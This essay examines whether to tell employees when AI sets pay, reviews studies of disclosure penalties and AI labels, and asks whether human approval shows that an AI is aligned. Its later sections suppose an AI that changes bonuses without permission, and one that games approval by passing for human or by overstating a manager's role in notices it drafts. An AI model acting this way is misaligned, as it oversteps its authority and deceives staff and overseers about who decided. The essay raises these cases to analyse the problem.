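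Article 50 already applies, but only to certain uses of AI. The law firm Reed Smith summarises these as AI that interacts directly with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition, deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. If a chatbot tells an employee about her bonus, it must be clear that she is dealing with a chatbot, but Article 50 does not require her employer to tell her that an AI also chose the amount.

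New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion, so the firm could let an AI set bonuses there without giving notice under that law. When the law applies, the employer has to say that it will use an automated tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. California's regulations do cover bonuses. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgement in decisions about pay, hiring, housing, loans, education or healthcare will have to give notice beforehand and explain the decision to people who ask.

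Most of these duties shrink or disappear once a human plays a large enough part in the decision, which gives employers a reason to add a reviewer who never changes anything. California tries to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer know how to interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

### What does admitting to AI cost?

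People who disclose that they used AI are trusted less. Schilke and Reimann found this in 13 experiments published in 2025, on work as different as financial analysis, university teaching and art, and later tried to explain it in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people have assumptions about how a job is normally done, and that admitting to using AI breaks them. Suppose a human resources manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Her colleagues may think that people don't normally hire this way, that she has avoided the effort of reading the applications, and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement. The researchers call these concerns typicality, commitment and authenticity.

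The researchers first looked for the concerns in people's written answers to questions about AI use, then ran an experiment with invented scenarios and repeated it. Disclosure lowered ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity, in that order, and the lower ratings accounted statistically for the loss of trust. The order is harder to establish than the loss of trust, because the experiment varied only the disclosure, and someone who already distrusts the manager may rate her lower on all three.

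If they are right, part of the drop in acceptance should fade as AI becomes normal at work. Schilke and Reimann cite surveys in which 20% to 40% of Americans already used it regularly in their jobs. Using AI will soon be normal, if it isn't already, but a manager can still look lazy for using it even if everyone else does.

These experiments concern trust in the person who used the AI, not acceptance of a decision that an AI made alone, where there may be no manager to suspect of cutting corners. They do help explain why a manager who only took an AI's advice might hide it.

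In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins had 547 people read a work email or social media post from someone called JT in favour of remote work. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had let an AI write it all without checking it. Those who learned of any AI involvement found the message less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less willing to rely on it. Yet participants also thought it important that people disclose their use of AI, which puts the manager in an awkward position.

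The comparison may exaggerate what JT could gain by not disclosing AI use. In the human version, participants read that JT had used no AI. Most people who hide their AI use don't lie about it so directly, and their readers may already suspect it.

### Bargaining under an AI label

The most concrete estimate of the loss from disclosure comes from a game played for money. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, recruited 2,234 people in the United States and put them in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. One randomly chosen round determined everyone's bonus.

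All the players were human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Nobody saw their own label. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5p a round, about 18% less than the 87.9p earned by those labelled human.

Less than a third of the gap came from leaving the "AI" players out of deals. They took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for "Human" players. The rest came from worse terms when they were included. The terms were already worse in the opening offers, where human-labelled players facing one opponent of each kind offered the "Human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Even when all three players agreed to a deal, the "AI" players got about 12p less. The gap did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds.

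The AI label's cost also depends on the comparison group. In groups where everyone had a human label, players earned 80.5p. Compared with them, the "AI" players lost about 8p because of the label, and the other 7p or so of the gap was a gain for the "Human" players in the same groups.

Some groups read that the AI acted independently, and others that it acted for a human. The gap was 16.0p for independent AIs and 14.8p for delegates, although people might be expected to be more generous when a person will receive the money. The experiment can't settle whether the description makes a difference, because its margin of error includes a gap about 8p smaller for delegates, which is half the gap for independent AIs.

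This is a stylised game with a few pence at stake, and real AI agents may bargain better or worse than people do. Still, the result bears on who is harmed by disclosure. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might let an AI agent negotiate her rent. Under Article 50, the landlord would probably have to be told that he is dealing with an AI, and he might offer her worse terms as a result. A richer tenant could avoid the problem by hiring a human. Godazgar and colleagues point out that checking who takes part in an agreement would miss most of this disadvantage, because it lies in the terms.

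### The case for keeping quiet

The best argument for not telling people is that disclosure can make them judge the same decision worse for no good reason. If an employee would have accepted £3,000 from a manager but rejects it from an AI, and both used the same sales figures and allow the same appeal, it is hard to see how learning that an AI made the decision justifies the difference.

Such reactions can also lead a firm to make worse decisions. Suppose, hypothetically, that managers divide bonuses unfairly for 10 teams in 100 and an AI does so for 5. If staff object when told that an AI made the decision, and the firm goes back to using managers, five more teams in every 100 will get an unfair split, and those harmed may include people who never objected.

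Voluntary disclosure is also unfair to honest people. If two managers use the same AI and only one admits it, only that manager loses trust, so a voluntary code would mostly penalize the people who follow it. Suppose a manager's approval falls 8 points after admitting AI use and 20 points after getting caught hiding it. Hiding it then preserves more approval, on average, if the chance of discovery is below 40% (8 ÷ 20).

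This last point supports compulsory disclosure with enforcement, which makes hiding AI use riskier and stops honest managers from standing out. Such a rule won't remove the penalty for disclosing, since Schilke and Reimann found one even when disclosure was compulsory. If few people obey the rule, it could make things worse, because readers would assume that unlabelled AI work was human.

The argument from better decisions is also limited, because disclosure doesn't always cancel the benefit of AI. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, openly labelled AI feedback still did better than openly labelled human feedback. A firm whose AI is much better than its managers can often tell staff they are dealing with AI and still benefit from using it. If the advantage disappears once staff know, it was probably small.

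### Why tell people anyway?

Telling people helps them find mistakes. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that people who don't know why a system refused them credit, housing or a job can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, says in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

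An employee who knows that an AI made a decision has a better idea of where to look for the cause of a mistake. If a manager overlooked three months when she covered for a sick colleague, she might remind him. If the AI overlooked them, probably nobody entered them in the data, and her colleagues in other teams may have the same problem. None of them could discover the pattern if each thought their own manager had been careless.

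She also needs to know whom to hold responsible. A manager who passes off an AI's figure as his own harms himself as well as her. He takes the blame for reasoning he can't explain, and he protects whoever bought the system, decided what it should reward and failed to test it.

Consent is another reason to tell people, though a weaker one at work than it seems. People can't consent to AI decisions they don't know about, but telling employees who can't afford to leave doesn't secure their consent. Knowing is useful to them mainly because it lets them complain, join with colleagues or vote for different rules.

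Finally, a firm that keeps quiet is betting that people won't find out, and trust falls further after exposure than after disclosure. A firm with hundreds of staff, a software supplier and a payroll department would find it hard to keep the secret for years. Discovery would also lead staff to doubt decisions that managers really did make, because staff could no longer tell which ones those were.

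None of this requires a notice for every use of software. If a manager runs a spelling check on a bonus letter, telling the employee gives her nothing to contest. The case for telling people grows with how much harm a mistake could do, how much the AI contributed, and how much the person could do with the information. The legal thresholds reflect the first two factors reasonably well but the third less well, and an organisation can meet some of the thresholds with a notice the reader can't act on.

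### Could the firm announce its silence?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it would fail once people knew about it. The firm's policy would be something like, "We won't tell you when an AI sets your bonus, because you would accept it less." Staff who read this would start to suspect an AI behind every bonus, so the policy would no longer raise acceptance.

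We can see why from the earlier invented figures, in which a split gets 64% approval under a manager's name and 52% under an AI's. Suppose an AI makes half the decisions.

- If the firm says who made each one, average approval is 58%, halfway between 64% and 52%.
- If it announces that half are the AI's but never says which, staff who judge by the odds will give every split 58%.

The average is the same. On these assumptions, silence can raise average approval only if people underestimate how often the AI decides. In the original example, staff thought there was only a one-in-three chance that an AI had chosen the split, and the firm's 8 points come entirely from that mistake.

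People do make such mistakes. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, an AI wrote all the policy messages, but 39% of readers who saw no label thought a human had written theirs. Another 31% guessed that it was AI, and the rest weren't sure. Real people may not judge strictly by the odds either. They might think less about the author when nobody mentions it, in which case even an announced policy of not disclosing authorship would raise approval a little. Or they might resent not knowing, and approval would fall below 58%.

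Not everyone accepts Kant's test. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that an act could be right if done in secret even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly. On his view, a firm with a much fairer AI might be right to deceive its staff about using it. But the firm saves money and avoids arguments by keeping quiet, so it is a poor judge of whether the secrecy benefits its staff, and the secrecy stops anyone else from checking.

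Some kinds of concealment pass the test easily. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that judges hear the playing before they see the player, and everyone knows about the screen. A firm could similarly announce that staff will see each split, and the reasons for it, a day before they learn who chose it. The time limit for appeals would start only once they knew. Staff could then judge the split on its merits and still have everything they need to contest it. It is unclear whether this would work, since they may change their minds when they learn who chose the split.

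Kant recognised that a policy can pass the test and still be unfair, because someone with enough power doesn't need to hide what they are doing. For example, an employer in a town with few other jobs could announce that an AI sets everyone's pay and that nobody may appeal.

### "Made by AI" leaves out too much

A truthful label can still mislead people. In a 2024 study, Altay and Gilardi found that readers thought news headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. As Sahebi and colleagues summarise it, the explanation is that readers assumed an AI had done everything without human oversight.

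The same could happen with "An AI was involved in this decision." An employee might imagine that software chose her pay alone, when a manager spent an hour on it and used an AI to check his sums. Her lower rating would then be a reaction to her mistaken belief about how the decision was made.

One remedy is a label with several grades. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels with 505 Americans, who rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. One group saw no label, and the other four saw labels attributing the comments to a human, a human with AI assistance, an AI with human assistance, or an AI.

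| Label | Average rating of the fallacious comments' logic (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean a human's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas refined by a human. Swapping "human" and "AI" in the label changed ratings by almost 0.8 points, though the comments were the same.

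People were about as critical with the AI label as with no label. The human labels made them miss bad reasoning, and those readers also finished about three minutes sooner. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The effect is surprisingly large, and judging a stranger's comments is very different from judging one's own pay, so the study needs repeating before anyone bases a law on it.

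Humans had written the comments with AI assistance, so the accurate label was one of the two that led people to overrate fallacies. An employer could exploit this without lying. If a manager spends five seconds approving an AI's figure, "decided by your manager with AI assistance" is arguably true. It may also take the decision outside some of the disclosure laws and make staff less likely to notice a mistake.

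### When the label makes people too accepting

An AI label can also raise acceptance. Workers in Dong and colleagues' Minecraft study put up with lower pay from one AI manager, so an honest notice could lead staff to accept pay they ought to question.

The label also doesn't reliably put people on their guard. The AI-written policy messages changed readers' support for a policy by almost 10 points on average, and the difference between readers who saw an AI label and those who saw none was about a tenth of a point. This label would therefore do very little for a government that wants to protect people from persuasion. Responsibility and the ability to contest mistakes are stronger reasons for a government to require labels.

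Managers may also be tempted to blame the AI for their own choices. A manager who wants to favour a friend could adjust the system's settings and then truthfully announce that an AI chose the split, or he could choose the split himself and attribute it to the AI. A rule that only requires firms to disclose AI involvement does little to prevent either. It also has to require them to disclose what humans did, including who set the system's goals.

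Information about results would help more than another warning. A Minecraft worker would have had reason to be suspicious after learning that the AI gave the top rating 1% of the time, compared with 46% for human managers, but not after learning only that an AI had rated them.

### What should a notice contain?

A useful notice says who decided, what humans did, how well the system performs and how to appeal. For the employee with £2,000, it might read:

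> An AI system chose your bonus. It used your sales for the past year and did not consider absences or time spent covering for colleagues. Our head of sales decided what the system should reward. She checks one bonus in ten and did not check yours. Last year two managers independently re-examined 200 of the system's decisions and would have changed 14. If you think your bonus is wrong and appeal, a manager who can change it will review it. Of the 40 people who appealed last year, 12 got more.

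The notice describes what people did and avoids labels such as "AI-assisted", which readers have to interpret. "She did not check yours" may be the most uncomfortable sentence for the firm to write, but it keeps readers from assuming more human oversight than there was. If the head of sales had done a check, the firm could state how long she spent on it and how often she changes the system's figures.

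From the sentence about absences, the employee knows exactly what to raise in an appeal. This is close to what the Court of Justice asked for in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

Performance figures are useful only if they are accurate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a display that shows how much evidence supports a text, as an alternative to labelling its author. Without any signal, their 81 participants rated fabricated summaries about as highly as true ones, but with the display they distinguished the two very well (d = 1.82). However, the researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always correct. When they tested an automatic version on 200 AI answers, it was barely better than chance at detecting false ones, scoring 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

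People who trust a good indicator would presumably trust a bad one too. An employer that reports its own AI's error rate has an incentive to choose a flattering measure, so somebody independent should check the figure. The employer also has to define "error" in the notice. The invented figure of 14 out of 200 means only that two managers disagreed with the system, and they may have been wrong.

People also need honest information about appeals. If the reviewer sees the AI's figure first and has five minutes for each case, the right to appeal may reassure people without correcting many mistakes. Publishing how many appeals succeed gives staff some way to judge whether the process works, although a low number could mean either that the system decides well or that the reviewer is unwilling to overturn it.

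The firm could also send the same kind of notice when a manager sets a bonus, stating what he considered, how often other managers disagree with him, and how to appeal. Staff could then compare the manager with the software on the things that affect them, and some managers have worse records than the software. Staff who still preferred the manager would know his error rate when they chose him.

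## Does approval show that an AI is aligned if voters do not know who decided?

AI developers use people's approval both to train an AI and to test it. To train it, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the AI until its answers score well with the second model. To test it, they ask new people whether they like what the finished AI does. They count a good result as evidence of alignment, but an AI trained to win approval should do well on this test whether or not it does anything else well.

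Approval also depends on whether people know who decided. In the bonus example, 60% of staff approve of the AI's split when they don't know who chose it, and 52% approve when they do. A developer who wants to call the AI aligned has to decide which approval rate to use as evidence.

### Training an AI to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to share out money in a four-player game in a way that people would vote for. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" then divided it.

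The AI's rule for dividing it competed against three standard ones:

- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share, whatever they put in.
- **Libertarian:** each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on what fraction of their own coins each player put in.

Suppose the richer player puts in 8 of her 10 coins and the others, who have 4 each, put in everything. The fund then holds 20 coins and grows to 32.

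| Rule | Richer player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Libertarian | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.7 | 8.4 |

All three rules have drawbacks. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she contributes, so she earns most by keeping everything and taking her share of what the others put in. Contributions did fall as the game went on. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but leaves the richer player well ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule can give the richer player less than she put in, as it does here, and richer players did not learn to contribute more under it.

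Koster and colleagues trained the AI to find rules that people would vote for, without giving it a definition of a fair division. They recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted, and rewarded the AI when its rules won votes from these simulated players. Then they tried the best rule on real people, added the new data and repeated the process. The final rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins.

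To test the AI's rule, new groups played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final set of rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Voters | Share who chose the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
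| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 63.3% |

The human referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

### What did the vote prove?

These votes are better evidence than most surveys because the players had experienced both rules and had money at stake. They were also real people the AI had not trained on, so its rule did more than exploit mistakes in the simulated voters.

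The AI's rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule only narrowly, though, and in the most unequal groups it got 47.4% of the vote, which is not reliably different from a tie. The contest with human referees covered only groups in which the poorer players had 4 coins each.

Players in the votes on the three standard rules also didn't know that an AI had designed one of the rules they were choosing between, so their votes measured blind approval. Koster and colleagues write that players learned only that referee A would divide the money in the first ten rounds and referee B in the next ten. Each referee had a letter, a colour and a symbol.

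Knowing about the AI might have changed the closest result. If 80 of the 1,744 voters had switched away from the AI's rule after learning who designed each rule, it would have lost to the liberal egalitarian one. For it to lose to the strict egalitarian rule, 126 of 776 voters would have had to switch. Nobody knows whether that many would have switched, or whether knowing would have helped or hurt the AI's rule. Respondents in the EU budget experiment rated an AI lower than politicians, but most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose an algorithm to redistribute their earnings.

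A vote also provides little information about the people who lost it. In these four-player groups, the better-off player was the likely loser, since the other three usually had less. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that in other settings the same method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest building protections for minorities into what the AI maximises.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to calling any of this democratic. They describe it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. In one influential theory, democracy is a competition between leaders whom voters can remove. In another, organised groups press their members' interests, and in a third, citizens argue with one another and may change their minds. The players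 in the game did none of these things. Sætra and colleagues also worry that careless use of the word "democratic" will make rule by experts look respectable and leave power with the companies that own the data and computers.

Part of this complaint is about a name, and Koster and colleagues could accept that part without changing their results. The point about changing one's mind matters more for alignment. Training a system to satisfy people's existing preferences cannot reveal what they would want after hearing from the person who loses most. The players did learn from experience, but only how each rule affected the game.

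Koster and colleagues also say that their results do not support "AI government". They see the method as a way to design policies that elected representatives could then adopt or reject. This answers much of the worry about who rules, but it increases the need to test whether voters would approve of a rule they knew an AI had designed. Politicians who proposed the AI's rule would have to say where it came from, so voters would no longer be choosing between options labelled only A and B.

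### What did users of the Habermas Machine know?

Two years later, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used approval to train an AI that people would use openly. The AI, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to write a statement that a group of people who disagree can all endorse.

Members of a small group privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. Members rank and criticise the resulting statements, and the system writes new versions.

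Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group wrote a statement for the others and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it to the machine's. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), and length affected people's ratings, but people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

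The article doesn't establish whether the 56% preference for the AI mediator was another blind vote or whether people knew which statement the AI wrote. In describing the general procedure, Tessler and colleagues say that participants "were made aware that the group statements were generated by an algorithm". The machine wrote every statement in most of the experiments, so approval in those experiments was informed. But in the comparison with human mediators, people saw one AI statement and one human statement, and the article doesn't say whether either was labelled.

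The other experiments show that people who know about an AI mediator can still find it useful. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the share on one side of a question and the share on the other, rose by about eight percentage points, but it didn't rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. Members of the minority made up 29% of a group on average, but their views had a weight of about 36% in the machine's revised statements. An AI trained on approval therefore doesn't have to ignore the minority, at least if its designers give it a way to respond to objections.

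However, people were approving a text, and nobody had to live with a decision based on it. One criticism, published in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, is that the researchers measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another. Two neighbours could endorse the same paragraph about the voting age without gaining any respect for each other.

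### Can a label win too much trust?

Informed approval also has a weakness, because people can know that an AI was involved and still misunderstand what it did. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in a letter to Science in May 2025. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, participants may have seen the Habermas Machine as objective because they misunderstood its designers' choices, such as how to rank statements and tune the model.

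Suppose a system predicts how much five people will agree with two statements, on a scale from 0 to 10. The predicted scores are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 for the first statement, and 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6 for the second. A designer who adds up the scores will pick the first statement, by 37 to 34, while one who wants to protect the least satisfied person will pick the second. Either designer can truthfully say that an algorithm found the group's common ground, and a participant who hears only this may think the designer had no choice to make.

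There is some evidence that people give AI this sort of credit. Stanford University (2025) describes a study by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more open to messages opposing their own views when told the messages came from an AI. Participants thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The labelled policy messages discussed earlier changed minds equally whatever the label, so the effect may depend on whether the reader starts out opposed.

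Tessler's team does not seem to have published a formal reply to Cohen and Kugelberg. The closest thing is a later essay by many of the same researchers, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the way a system combines people's preferences reflects a view of fairness, and suggest letting participants see and correct its predictions of how they would rank the statements. That would help with participants' misunderstandings about their own votes. But when they discuss attitudes to algorithms, they mainly worry that people will trust the machine too little, while Cohen and Kugelberg worry that people trusted it for the wrong reasons.

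An experiment could test the objection. Researchers would explain plainly to half the groups how the machine chooses statements, including at least one other method its designers could have used, and tell the rest only that an algorithm wrote the statements. If endorsement was lower in the groups that got the explanation, some of the original approval depended on participants not knowing how the statements were chosen.

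### People who never take part

The Habermas Machine's users had all agreed to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people, chosen to resemble the German population, about their willingness to join citizens' discussions in which either an AI or humans did jobs such as summarising arguments, checking facts and translating. Each person read descriptions of six jobs, three done by AI and three by humans.

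People were less willing to join when an AI did the job, by 0.30 points or about 0.15 standard deviations. They also expected the discussion to be worse, by 0.29 points or a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Both effects are small, and the design may have enlarged them by letting people compare AI with humans. People disliked having an AI summarise or organise arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does, but they rated it about the same as humans for checking facts.

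The results seem to conflict with those of Tessler and colleagues. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest this is because their respondents only read about AI, while users of the Habermas Machine experienced it, which may make people more favourable. They add that most people deciding whether to attend a real event would also have to rely on a description.

Reluctance to join can distort any later measure of approval. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance, so those who stay away will mostly be people who distrust it. Suppose a town invites 60 people who like AI and 40 who are wary of it, and 70% of the first group and 40% of the second would approve of the AI's work. Approval would be 58% if everyone came, but 62.5% among those attending if half the wary people stayed home.

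A blind test would avoid this problem but create another, because wary people might attend only because nobody told them about the AI.

### Approval while the money moved

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, measured how an AI affected a decision as well as what people thought of the AI. Their 879 participants worked in groups of three and helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants each proposed a split of a budget among three of the charities, discussed it with their group by text for five minutes, and then proposed a final split. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

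In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as agreeing too quickly. Participants knew when an AI was present. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, which was already high, but participants preferred the rounds with an AI. Many said the AI made the discussion more inclusive.

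The AIs also changed where the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the AI that looked for problems, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised, than with no AI. From reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the AIs kept repeating splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which gave those proposals more weight. They had not planned to compare the charities' shares, but both differences remain statistically significant after correcting for checking nine charities and two AIs.

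Parisi and colleagues also give little evidence for their claim that participants trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the AIs shifted the money, a combination that would be worrying. None of the survey questions they list is about trust, and participants felt no more heard with an AI (4.4 out of 5) than without one (4.5). Participation didn't become more balanced either, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. There is better evidence that participants preferred having an AI, although it was moving their money in a direction nobody had chosen.

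The shift may not have done any harm. Discussion is supposed to change people's minds, and perhaps the women's fund deserved less. A human facilitator might also have shifted the money, but the experiments didn't include one. Participants couldn't judge the shift, though, because each group saw a different set of charities in every round, so nobody could compare the same choice with and without the AI. The shift appeared only when the researchers averaged over many groups.

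Their approval was informed in the sense that they knew about the AI. Disclosure did not help them notice what it was doing.

### Separating the decision from its label

Knowing who the author is can reverse which option people prefer. HSE University reports a study in which people tended to prefer AI-written answers when they didn't know who wrote them, but shifted towards human-written ones once they knew.

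A developer who sees such a reversal needs to know how much of it comes from the decision and how much from the label. Suppose a firm's AI proposes split X of a bonus pool and one of its managers proposes split Y. Researchers show each split to separate groups of staff, with no label, a human label or an AI label, and record how many approve. The figures are invented.

| Split | No label | Human label | AI label |
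|---|---|---|---|
| X (really the AI's) | 60% | 64% | 52% |
| Y (really the manager's) | 50% | 55% | 48% |

In the blind comparison, the AI's split wins by 10 points (60 − 50). Under true labels it loses by 3 (52 − 55). The 3-point loss has two parts:

- **Content:** with a human label on both, X beats Y by 9 points (64 − 55).
- **Label:** replacing X's human label with an AI label costs it 12 points (52 − 64).

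Together they give 9 − 12 = −3. Staff like the AI's split better, but they mind its author more.

The loss can also be divided another way. With an AI label on both, X beats Y by only 4 points (52 − 48), and the AI label lowers approval of Y by 7 points (48 − 55), which gives 4 − 7 = −3. The two answers differ because the AI label lowers approval of X more than approval of Y. Perhaps X gives one employee much less than the others, and staff are more willing to accept that from a manager who knows her. A researcher should report both versions, or their average, which here is 6.5 points for content and −9.5 for the label. In both versions, X is the better-liked split but loses because of its label.

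X's 10-point lead in the blind test doesn't measure content alone either, because people guess who decided. If, as assumed earlier, staff judge an unlabelled split by who they guess chose it, then two-thirds of those who saw X thought a manager had chosen it, compared with two in seven of those who saw Y. If two-thirds had guessed a manager for Y as well, its approval would have been about 52.7% and X's lead only 7.3 points. The other 2.7 points come from X looking more like a person's work. Researchers who run a blind test should therefore ask people afterwards who they thought had decided.

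### Measuring the label without lying

To fill in the table, somebody had to falsely label X as a manager's choice and Y as an AI's. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants and explain afterwards, but an employer that misled its staff about who decided their actual pay would damage the trust it wanted to measure.

A firm can avoid false labels by finding cases in which a manager and an AI independently chose the same split. It could be done in four steps:

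1. The firm gives a manager and the AI the same information about several hundred teams, and neither sees the other's choices.
2. Both choose from a short list of possible splits. (There are 231 ways to divide £10,000 among three people in steps of £500, so without a list they would rarely agree.)
3. For teams where they agree, the researchers randomly tell some staff that a manager chose the split and others that an AI did. Both statements are true.
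4. For teams where they disagree, staff see the manager's split or the AI's, with either a true label or none.

The third step measures the label's effect on identical decisions, which Chugunova and Luhan's experiment could not do. The fourth step shows which split wins under each condition. If the AI label lowers support by 10 points when the AI and the human choose the same split, but the AI's splits lose by 3 points under true labels, then the content of the AI's splits gives them an advantage of roughly 7 points.

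That last calculation assumes the label lowers approval as much when the manager and the AI disagree as when they agree, which may be wrong. The two will mostly agree on easy cases, where staff can see that the split is reasonable. When they disagree, staff have less evidence to judge the split by and may rely more on who decided. The AI must also not have learned from that manager's past decisions, or the two would not be independent.

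The labels are true but incomplete, since neither group hears that the other decision-maker reached the same answer. The researchers should tell everyone this afterwards and, if the money is real, before the deadline for appeals.

Such a study also needs many participants. If each person gives one answer, an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference (64% against 52%) requires about 260 people per label. The same chance of detecting the 3-point difference between 55% and 52% requires about 4,300 per label. Most firms could therefore measure a large label effect, but could not tell which split narrowly wins when the labels are true.

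### Two questions, and one that neither answers

Blind approval mainly measures whether people like the features of a decision that they can see. It is the better measure for choosing between two ways of dividing a bonus pool, because prejudice against AI can't lead voters to reject the fairer one. Koster and colleagues wanted to compare such rules, so hiding the designer was reasonable.

Informed approval measures whether people will accept this decision from this decision-maker, so it better predicts what will happen when the firm announces its new system. It also captures objections that are unrelated to the numbers. Suppose an AI assistant is assigned to prepare the payroll but also changes everyone's bonus without permission, and its split happens to be excellent. Staff would approve the split in a blind test, but many would rightly object if they knew what the assistant had done. An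 AI overstepping its authority is a central worry in alignment, and a blind vote on the outcome can't detect it.

The firm can't tell from the gap alone which figure to trust. If the 12 points come from staff who wrongly believe that the AI ignored their sales, informed approval understates how good the decision is. If they come from staff who know that nobody will hear an appeal, blind approval leaves out something that matters. The firm has to ask people why they changed their minds and check whether their reasons are true. Even then, it will not have shown that the AI is entitled to decide, because that depends on moral arguments rather than a vote.

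Both figures also leave out harms that people don't notice. Parisi's participants could not see the shift away from one charity, and Dong's Minecraft workers accepted lower pay from one AI without a detectable drop in perceived fairness. Suppose split X comes from a system that slightly underpays anyone who has recently taken parental leave. Each team sees only its own three bonuses, and a bonus that is £200 too low looks like ordinary variation. All the teams might approve, with or without a label. Someone would have to compare hundreds of bonuses to find the pattern.

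### What would training on approval reward?

An AI that is rewarded for approval will tend to exploit whatever a test misses. The effect differs between blind and informed approval.

If voters do not know who decided, an AI can raise its approval by passing for human. On the assumptions above, approval of X rises by 1.2 points for each extra 10% of staff who guess that a manager chose it. An AI that explains its splits in writing could gain these points by sounding like a long-time employee, without improving the splits. The developer might never intend this and could not detect it from the approval figures.

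Training on informed approval removes that reward, since everyone knows an AI decided. A penalty that was the same for every option wouldn't affect which one the AI learned to choose, but the penalty can vary. Suppose a third split, Z, gives everyone the same amount, and gets 54% approval with no label and 53% with an AI label. Blind training would favour X (60% against 54%), while informed training would favour Z (53% against 52%). With informed training, the AI would learn to make the decisions that people most readily accept from an AI. That is sensible if staff are right that the AI can't judge individual performance, but if they are wrong, the best salesperson loses money because of her colleagues' mistake.

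Informed training can also reward an AI for playing down its role if it has some control over the notice. Readers in the experiment with graded labels were about as uncritical of "human with AI assistance" as of "human", so an AI that drafts its own notices could raise its score by exaggerating what a manager did. The firm should write the label itself and prevent the AI from changing it.

An AI can win either kind of approval by pleasing a majority. Koster and colleagues suggest that learning from votes may make an AI less likely to adopt unfair policies, but this depends on how the people who lose out can respond. In another experiment, they trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it favoured the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. When real people played, the richer players soon stopped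 contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of voters preferred the original AI's rule.

An employee with a small bonus has no such power, because the pool is fixed before anyone divides it. If all three members of the sales team vote for whichever split pays them more, £5,500, £4,500 and nothing beats the original £5,000, £3,000 and £2,000 by two votes to one. Training an AI on those votes would reward it for leaving one person with nothing, because most of the team would approve. Staff may be less selfish than this, but if they aren't, the training wouldn't protect the third employee.

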